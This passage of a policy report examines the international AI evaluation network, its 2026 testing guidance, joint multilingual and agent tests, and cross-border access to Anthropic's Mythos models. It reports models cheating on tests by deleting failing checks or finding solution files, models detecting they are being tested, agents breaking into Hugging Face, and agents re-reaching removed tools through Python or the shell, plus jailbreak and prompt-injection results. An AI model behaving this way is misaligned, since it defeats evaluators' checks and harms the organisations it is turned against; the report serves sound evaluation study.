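The later statements of purpose no longer mention reducing risks or agreeing on what test results mean, and critics can reasonably call this a retreat. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated it as part of a wider trend. When the US Commerce Department renamed its institute in 2025, it complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). The trend continued in May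 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* linked that change to President Trump's approach to AI.

The change also affects what the members discuss. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists, as one of its open questions, whether evaluations should use risk models at all. A risk model is a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. The question is natural for a network devoted to measurement, though it would be strange for one devoted to safety.

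Alternatively, the members may have chosen work they could agree on. The British government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Before the first meeting, CSIS had advised the members to do a few specific projects well, then develop a common approach to testing. Governments can agree on how to run a test even if they disagree about how much risk to accept. Some American supporters of the institutes also played down the change of name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the new US centre as continuing the old institute's core mission.

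The Network's record gives this second reading some support. The 2024 statement qualified each of its four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members gave up intentions more than commitments. They also produced their first detailed guidance only after the change of name. But the Network's work has still narrowed, since synthetic content research, which took up much of the first meeting, appears in neither the February consensus nor the July document.

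### What the United States wants from it

In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government says it takes part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises to keep advocating for US interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also tasks the centre with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

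This is in some tension with US membership in the same group as the EU's AI Office, which sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions after the summer's break-ins. But the underlying interest predates the Trump administration. The American hosts of the 2024 meeting hoped to avoid a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", and CSIS recommended the Network partly as a way to influence European rules for American companies.

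Self-interest could affect which subjects the members choose, and the July document openly builds on a NIST draft. But self-interest doesn't make the technical advice wrong, because statistical tools such as confidence intervals work the same way in every country.

### The July 2026 guidance

Most of the eight points of the February consensus describe good scientific practice in general. Evaluators should have a clear objective, publish enough for others to repeat the work, check its quality, report each evaluation separately and state how uncertain the results are. They should also make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, choose settings that fit the purpose, and consider different languages and cultures.

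The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* sets out steps for applying these principles. It is for third-party evaluators, which test models on behalf of others or the public. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests instead of building their own.

An evaluator starts by writing down why the test is necessary and exactly what it should measure. "Medical ability" is too vague, because a model might be able to list the symptoms of a disease but not summarise a patient's notes. The Network wants evaluators to measure such skills separately and to explain how each test relates to real use.

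Evaluators then look for a suitable public test, reading some of the questions themselves where they can. A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. A test may be contaminated, meaning its questions have leaked into a model's training data, so the score partly reflects memorisation. Evaluators should also check the automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample.

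To make results comparable, evaluators should mark every model's answers by the same criteria. It is harder to decide whether to give every model the same instructions too. Identical instructions make sense for testing a particular prompt, but when the aim is to find out the most each model can do, they may favour models that respond well to that wording.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task in one try out of five, an attacker who can make ten independent tries unnoticed has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while a hospital that needs a correct answer the first time has a 20% chance of getting it.

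### How a capable model can look weak

Capability elicitation means adjusting the instructions and settings until a test shows what a model can do. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 hacking exercises under good conditions, but a tester gives it unclear instructions and too little room to reason. The model then refuses 20 of the exercises it could have solved, runs out of room on another 25, and gives five correct answers in a format the marking software doesn't recognise, so it scores 30%. A weaker model that can solve only 45 exercises, but has none of these problems, scores 45%. A government relying on these scores would worry more about the weaker model, and attackers would have months to find the instructions the tester missed.

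Too much adjustment causes the opposite error. Suppose a tester tries 20 different prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt is used. The scores would still vary by luck, and the best of the 20 would average about 69%. A tester who reported only that score would overstate the model's ability by about nine points.

The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with a handful of questions (usually two to five), tunes the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 100 questions, the sets might contain 3, 72 and 25.

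This protects against tuning that inflates the score, but it leaves few questions for the final test. A score of 20 out of 25, for example, is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 91%. When a test is small, using more of its questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. The Network accepts that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

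Even 100 final questions leave considerable doubt. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion paper from Canada's institute, gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Another model with 87 correct answers might therefore be no better. If the two scores were independent, each model would have to answer about 600 questions before a four-point gap could be clearly distinguished from chance.

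### Running the test and finding its faults

Evaluators should begin with small runs to find mistakes before paying for a full one. They should keep complete logs and record the model's version, provider and every important setting. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot does some of this work.

A wrong result can look normal in an average score. The model may have cheated by looking up answers online, deleting a check that it was failing or finding a solution file in the test environment. It may behave differently because it has detected the test, and its reasoning may not show this. The provider may be running a compressed version of the model that performs worse than the original. The Network mainly recommends reading the transcripts, using software to search them when there are too many to read. It also advises evaluators to isolate the test environment and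 turn off internet access unless the test needs it.

That same month, AISI's own agents acted on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately left the connection open. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, so AISI was not ignoring it.

### What the guidance leaves out

The document excludes most of the tests that would bear directly on the incidents of 2026. It leaves out agent tests, red-teaming (in which testers attack a model or try to get around its safeguards), and tests of propensity, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, but a test of ability alone could not have shown that many of them would do so.

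The document also does not cover assessments that need specialist knowledge of a field, or studies of how much a model helps a person with a task such as making a weapon.

The most important omission for governments may be how to interpret results. The document can help an evaluator establish that a model solves 45% of a set of hacking exercises, with a sound margin of error, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a health ministry should change its plans because of that score.

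AISI says the members will next agree on best practices "with particular attention given to agentic capabilities". If they cover only capabilities, they will not address the harder problem of testing whether an agent stays within the limits set for it.

### What a resilience planner can use

A planner can already use the guidance to question a supplier. If the vendor of the hospital's scheduling agent advertises a score of 95%, the hospital can ask which version of the model the vendor tested, how many questions the test had, how many attempts the model got and what the margin of error was, because the score shows little without those details.

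Even good answers would be more about the model than the agent. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), another companion paper, points out that a model that scores very well may fail once a company connects it to its own data, tools and filters. It recommends testing the whole system under realistic conditions, including its memory and outside connections, while keeping it isolated from live services.

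For the scheduling agent, that means giving it a copy of real rosters, some badly written referral letters and a booking system that sometimes stops responding. Testers should check how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself, because an agent that produces a good operating list by accessing the intensive care roster has not passed. The institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and testing again until they no longer occur.

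Such tests are expensive, and hospitals will struggle to compare results because their systems differ. The Singapore institute acknowledges that health care still lacks good tests of its own. France's contribution to the series, which AISI summarises, advises evaluators with little money to first ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change it. A hospital that intends to buy the agent whatever the results might do better to spend the money on its fallback.

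Published results are also likely to omit some details. The Canadian paper favours openness by default but would withhold attack techniques and dangerous test questions from the public. Evaluators could share those with trusted bodies, and ISED includes the Network's members among them. A hospital would see the public version and depend on its government for anything more.

### What the Network cannot do

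Before the first meeting, some supporters hoped for much more than testing guides. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested a permanent secretariat, a system for responding quickly to AI failures across borders, and mutual recognition of evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten places. The Network now has a coordinator, but its published accounts of its work in 2026 describe neither an emergency procedure nor mutual recognition. Common methods are a necessary step towards recognition, since no institute would accept another's result without knowing how it was obtained.

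China and India are not members. China's absence matters more for testing, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Members can examine those models once they are public, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2 (the model Hugging Face's investigators used), but they cannot expect advance notice of upcoming Chinese releases. India's absence leaves out a huge number of users and languages, although the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

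CSIS warned that admitting more countries might slow the Network down and that some newcomers might have little expertise to offer. Members would also be more careful about what they share if rivals joined. Even among the present ten members, the British and American institutes have a special position because frontier developers work in their countries. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that these two institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

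The incidents of summer 2026 showed that the Network is far from being an emergency service. Its account of the Seoul meeting, published a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in, does not mention the break-in. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers the following two months and mentions companies, governments and an independent evaluator, but not the Network. Individual members did act, but under their own national or European authority: AISI investigated its own agents, the AI Office questioned developers, and CAISSI's parent agency helped write the American practices for control incidents.

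The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from the Network, published the international assessment. Its first thematic brief was about the break-in, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, and warned that agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them. The Network's members may have exchanged information about the incidents privately.

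## What have the institutes' joint tests found, and who ran them?

The Network's members ran three joint tests of AI models between late 2024 and mid-2025, which the Network has published. Members found that the same model can get quite different scores depending on the tester's settings, the language of the questions and the software that marks the answers. The scores are now mostly out of date because much stronger models have appeared since. Some institutes ran the models, while others, including Kenya's, contributed questions, translations and human judgement.

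| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual and hacking exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, two in each part |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | 699 prompts testing safeguards; two sets of hacking tasks | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | English, with 14 for general knowledge | Ten for the safeguards | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
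| Attempts | Not reported | One per prompt; ten per hacking task | One per task; ten per hacking task |
| Marking of safety tests | None, as the pilot tested ability only | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, checked by people |

### One model, three teams

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. They knew the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to see how three government teams would each run the same tests, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

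One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to how much text it let the model write. After the Singaporean team fixed this, the model scored 96.2% in its test.

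Suppose a hospital has four wards of 12 beds each and closes five beds, and a model has to work out how many are left. The model writes that 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 5 = 43, "so the hospital has 43 beds". Software that takes the last number as the answer marks this as correct. Software that accepts only a number by itself on the final line marks it as wrong, as does software that cuts the model off after "48". In Singapore's original run, about 101 of every 1,000 answers were marked wrong, compared with 38 after the fix, so the test set-up caused at least 63 of those apparent mistakes.

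The teams' results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed because of deliberate choices the teams made. An answer scores higher for containing the expected words and lower for adding extra ones. For example, if the expected answer is "brick hospital", "red brick hospital" scores 0.8 out of 1.

| Team | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, no solved examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
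| Singapore | Basic, four solved examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with reasoning before the answer | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

None of these scores is a mistake. The British result is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American result to what a determined one would. But the 9.4-point gap is far larger than either team's margin of error, because those margins leave out the effect of the tester's choices. Suppose a rival model scores three points lower than Llama whenever both get the same instructions. If the American team tested the rival and the British team tested Llama, the rival would score about 80 and Llama 73, and a government comparing the two reports would pick the weaker model.

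The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The solved examples were in English whatever the language of the question, which may also explain some of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran both models in every language, another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked those judgments. *Improving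 Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as safe and relevant. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the gap stayed within about 10 to 15 points. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

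Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in some languages the gap with English was large. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korean reviewers found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. If a hospital in Osaka, for example, chose a system because of its English safety score, it could be much less secure than it thought.

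Translation can also change what a test measures. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used an innocent-sounding word that means "copy". Another prompt asked for "Hello" in Spanish, but the translator had turned "Hello" into the Malay "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright for the Canadian reviewers, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

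A model can look safe because it is incompetent. Some Telugu answers were so garbled or irrelevant that reviewers found nothing harmful in them. The reviewers added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither verdict. This was sensible because failing to understand a dangerous request is different from refusing it.

Britain led the hacking part of the exercise. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and on each of 13,000 prompts from a French test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Network published no scores for this part, but reported that agreeing on instructions and software beforehand had saved time compared with the pilot.

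### How far can a machine judge be trusted?

Testers use AI judges because people cannot read every answer. In six of the ten languages, the AI judge disagreed with people more than 5% of the time, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious fault. For one set of prompts, Japan's reviewers examined 400 answers from each model and recorded whether they and the judge found each answer acceptable.

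| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Overall agreement on what was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with people on 95% of the second model's answers but missed almost two-thirds of the bad ones. A judge that accepted everything would have reached 92.5%, because only 30 of the 400 answers were bad. Testers should therefore report how many harmful answers a judge misses as well as how often it agrees with people overall.

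Japan's team thought the judge showed promise for screening answers, since it never rejected one that people had accepted. That seems generous, because the judge missed too many bad answers. A safety screen should catch nearly all of them, even if people then have to clear some false alarms.

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Japan's reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often. In the next exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet.

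### Testing agents on fraud and data leaks

In July 2025 the institutes jointly tested AI agents. Nine members took part, all except the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts of the exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents worked with simulated tools such as email and banking.

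In some of the 156 tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others tested prompt injection, in which the agent had to ignore a hidden instruction and still do the harmless work the user had asked for. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as sending a document to "Maria" when the address book had several Marias.

Averaged across nine languages, the larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. Both did worse than the chat models in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were too different for a close comparison. Each agent tried each task only once, so a two-point difference between languages amounts to about three tasks and may well be due to chance.

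The pass rates also measure skill as well as safety. An agent that failed to complete a harmless task because it misused a tool was counted as failing, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in this kind of failure. Low skill could also make an agent look safer. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English on some tasks, and Canada's reviewers suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, a more capable model could be more dangerous in Farsi.

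Some agents noticed they were in a test. One created a fake identity and used it in a simulated application for a social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases of such awareness in English. They recommended more realistic tests, but these can't fully solve the problem, because an agent may also mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did in 2026.

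The institutes used two AI judges this time, and both were less reliable than the single judge in the chat exercise. Depending on the language, the better one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Japan's results show how such errors can cancel out. On 25 English tasks with hidden instructions, people passed one agent 21 times and the better judge passed it 7 times. On 25 harmless but risky tasks, people passed the other agent 7 times and the same judge passed it 18 times. The totals look close, at 28 of 50 runs for people and 25 for the judge, even though the judge was badly wrong about both groups. France's team concluded that testers should report each kind of task separately.

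### What the hacking tests taught the testers

Britain led the other part of the agent exercise, and the EU's AI Office and Australia also ran models. They gave two open-weight models 79 fairly easy hacking tasks from InterCode and 40 professional-level ones from Cybench. With the standard instructions, the models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of their attempts on InterCode, but only about 10% and 8% on Cybench. These figures no longer describe the threat, because at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the best models' time horizon would have grown about twelvefold between July 2025 and December 2026.

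The testers changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes. One model used up its tokens repeating itself, and the other tended to stop early. A stronger model might benefit from the higher limit, so testers need to check this again for each generation of models.

The testers also varied the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choices are. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one of the two models tried a much wider variety of actions on the InterCode tasks, but its score fell by about 39%. The report's closing summary attributes this decline to the wrong model.

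Over repeated attempts, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, so a single attempt would have been weak evidence of whether it could do them. Uncertainty about the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test could make a model look weaker than it was. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not download a file that was available to anyone with a browser, and neither model ever solved the task. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though the problems did not always cause the failure.

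In one experiment, the testers removed the tool the models normally used to run Python programs, but left Python installed on the machine. The models often started Python from the command line instead. When the testers removed the command-line tool rather than the Python tool, the models issued its commands from inside Python. Their scores fell only slightly, although they used far more text. A hospital that wants to keep its scheduling agent out of the intensive care roster therefore has to block the agent's access in the roster system itself, as well as taking the roster off the agent's list of tools.

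### Who designs a test, and who can run it?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined how the institutes had divided this work. It recorded each member's role in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the last exercise. For seven of these, all from the pilot, the published report did not describe what the institute had done.

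| Institute | Exercises with a known role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain why some institutes have none.

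Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design (what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it) from authority over its infrastructure (the computers, data, funding and model access it needs). Kenya gained some say over design between the two 2025 exercises. In the multilingual exercise, it marked and analysed Kiswahili answers. For the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guide, and the published reports record no right for Kenya to run them again.

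This matters most after the exercise ends. If a new model comes out and Kenya's banks want to know whether it will help fraudsters who write in Kiswahili, an institute that can only write questions has to wait until someone else is willing to run them. Adan and colleagues found the same problem in a separate set of twelve African evaluation projects, where teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The researchers want each participant in future exercises to get direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

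There is a good practical argument for having one institute run everything, as now. The pilot had shown that separate teams can get different scores from the same model, and using one institute removes many of those differences. But in the hacking tests of July 2025, Britain, Australia and the AI Office each ran models after agreeing on the same software and starting settings, which offers a way to get consistency without giving one institute all the control. Kenya could run models this way too if it had the computers and staff.

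Outsiders can also use some of the materials. Singapore put the multilingual prompts and scoring methods into its free Moonshot software, and both models in that exercise are open-weight, so a Kenyan team could repeat the test if it paid for the computing. Small studies can be affordable. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on powerful processors for a speech recognition study, and a foundation paid for that time.

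Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. Because it relies on published documents, it cannot distinguish roles that nobody recorded from roles that never existed, or show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or preferred to contribute in other ways. Official accounts also differ on who led the agent exercise. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Singapore and Britain as the leaders in its report of a Network meeting, but its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* adds Japan, which the study records only as a contributor.

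Adan and colleagues also point out that the automated judges performed worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the exercise. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya ran no models. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the poor performance, and the earlier exercise gives a reason for doubt. The judge in that exercise did worst in Japanese, even though Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with the most disagreement. Lack of training data, the choice of judge and the difficulty of the tasks could all matter more than who was in charge. Still, people who know a language are best placed to notice when a judge is failing in it, and they can fix the problem sooner if they control the judge.

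### What can a country use?

These exercises were not meant to warn governments about a particular model, and the Network said that its February 2025 results did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. None of the tests involved a real hospital, a real power company or a team defending a network.

Countries can still use the methods, especially when buying AI systems for public services. If a Kenyan hospital wanted an agent that reads letters in Kiswahili, it could ask the vendor for safety results in Kiswahili and for the share of harmful actions that the automated judge missed. The vendor should have to search deliberately for harmful cases. If bad answers were as rare as in Japan's results for the second model, a random sample of 100 answers would contain only seven or eight bad ones, too few to tell whether the judge catches most of them.

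The exercises also gave institutes practice in working together. If two governments tested a worrying new model and got different scores, staff who had already compared settings and read each other's logs would probably find the reason faster. But nobody has shown that they could do it in time to help operators. An exercise in which several institutes had two days to test an unfamiliar model and then had to advise a hospital would be better evidence than more scores.

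Many countries could not take part in such an exercise. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found concrete work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the states it had measurements for. It reported that African countries had teams to respond to computer incidents but no dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya was already sending staff to the Network's exercises. It proposed an African institute and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, whereas the Network's safety exercises covered only one African language, Kiswahili.

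The 2026 papers by Vij and Seah and their colleagues report the 2025 exercises rather than new tests. Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise by October 2026, so the Network's published joint tests all predate the models that broke into real organisations that year.

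## How do governments share warnings and access to models?

The Network's joint tests were about methods, so its members could publish what they found. Governments share warnings about unreleased models or unfixed flaws more cautiously, mostly within intelligence alliances, between pairs of friendly institutes, or under agreements with developers. Countries outside those arrangements may receive these warnings late or not at all.

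### Why sensitive information bypasses the Network

Secrecy rules are one obstacle to sharing warnings. Governments normally share classified information only with people they have vetted or with foreign governments that have promised to protect it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, built such arrangements over decades. Six of the Network's ten members (the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside the alliance, and the Network's published statements set up no common system for handling secrets. In December, Britain heard about the encryption weaknesses through classified channels, while EU officials complained that they lacked reliable facts.

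The members also have different jobs, which makes trust harder. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so an American institute that sent it a company's confidential account of a dangerous flaw might be giving evidence to a regulator. A company that expected this would probably tell its own government less.

Developers also set conditions. A company that lets an institute test an unreleased model can limit who else sees the model or the results. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, when Anthropic negotiated with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they had to settle how much access the company itself would have to EU systems.

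### Agreements between two countries

British and Australian ministers signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety and security in Canberra on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its AI safety institute. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. The main terms appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

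| | UK and Australia | UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share knowledge of new AI capabilities and risks | The same, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Testing and research | Joint research on measuring and managing risks | Regular technical exchanges; the two will "explore" coordinated tests |
| Staff exchanges | Possible | Possible |
| Standards | Best practice for testing | Compatible AI security standards |
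| Resilience | Not among the published aims | Share lessons on domestic resilience |

The memorandum's published terms do not require either government to pass on a warning by a deadline, and they give neither government a right to test a model. An institute can pass on only what it knows, so Australia could not have received an earlier warning of the Medicare breach through the memorandum.

The Canadian agreement is more useful for warnings because it names a route for sensitive reports, the Five Eyes. The governments do not explain this choice, but they probably made it because the alliance already has vetted staff and secure systems. The drawback is that a hospital's IT manager has no security clearance. To help the hospital, an agency has to remove the secret information and publish an instruction, such as to disconnect a certain product until its maker repairs it.

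Lessons about resilience are easier to pass on. If a Canadian hospital found that its staff lost track of patients after two days of using paper records, a British hospital could use that finding without learning anything secret. The two governments have not said which lessons they will exchange.

Australia and Canada had already agreed on a similar memorandum in March (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). Australia, Britain and Canada now each have an agreement with the other two. All three already belonged to both the Five Eyes and the Network, so the agreements mostly deepen existing relationships. They offer little to a Network member such as Kenya, apart from the British and Australian promise to support the Network's work.

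### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The alliance also warns the public. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, two of them American, issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and gave a timeline of months, not years.

Sharing is urgent because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a security fix. If attackers need 60 days to build an attack from a newly published flaw, the hospital has a month to spare. If AI cuts that time to two days, the hospital is exposed for four weeks, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before.

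The Five Eyes cyber security agencies asked leaders to remove unnecessary connections, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for breaches, which they should assume will happen. The agencies concede that none of this advice is new. They give no measurements, so readers cannot check the basis for their timeline of "months". AISI's estimate of how fast models' hacking skills are growing does give that timeline some support.

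The agencies also urged defenders to use AI and called their partnership "deep and transparent". Ten days earlier, the US government had barred all foreigners, including citizens of the four partner countries, from using Anthropic's two strongest models.

### Who could use Claude Mythos?

Access to the Mythos models changed repeatedly in 2026, sometimes within days. Most of the dates below come from Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

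| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, mostly American, and AISI tests it |
| Early June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations and offers ENISA access |
| 12 June | Washington bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards |
| 26 June | Selected American companies and agencies get Mythos 5 back |
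| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without a prior test by AISI |
| September | ENISA begins testing Mythos 5, but not 5.1 |

The early partners in Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before other models gained similar abilities. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

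The June group covered more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. India is not in the Network, so membership was not a condition. Anthropic mostly chose organisations that provide critical infrastructure, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

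### What AISI found, and the "middle powers" plan

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the best-known foreign body to test Claude Mythos Preview early. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

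With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack a power plant. A newer version of the model finished both simulations in later tests. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

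AISI published the warning, so any government could read it. But publication did not let anyone else run the model on their own software, and Germany's BSI was still relying on British and American findings in May.

On 28 April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She promised best practice on evaluations for the July meeting of the institutes, where the Network completed its first guidance. The Australian memorandum followed in May and the Canadian renewal in October.

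These results are modest but real. The plan's weak point is that Britain can share its methods and findings but not Mythos, which belongs to an American company.

### The June ban and those left waiting

Anthropic received the American order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

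The order also affected ordinary businesses. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. An essential operator that had built its security work around either model would also have lost access without notice, and nobody in its own government could have restored it.

ENISA had the longest documented wait for access. It lost the offer days after receiving it and began testing about three months later, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission had said that it would secure access, if needed, once its powers under the AI Act began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. It is hard to tell whether this threat helped. ENISA got Mythos 5 the month after the powers began, but negotiations had begun in spring, and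 it still did not get the newest version.

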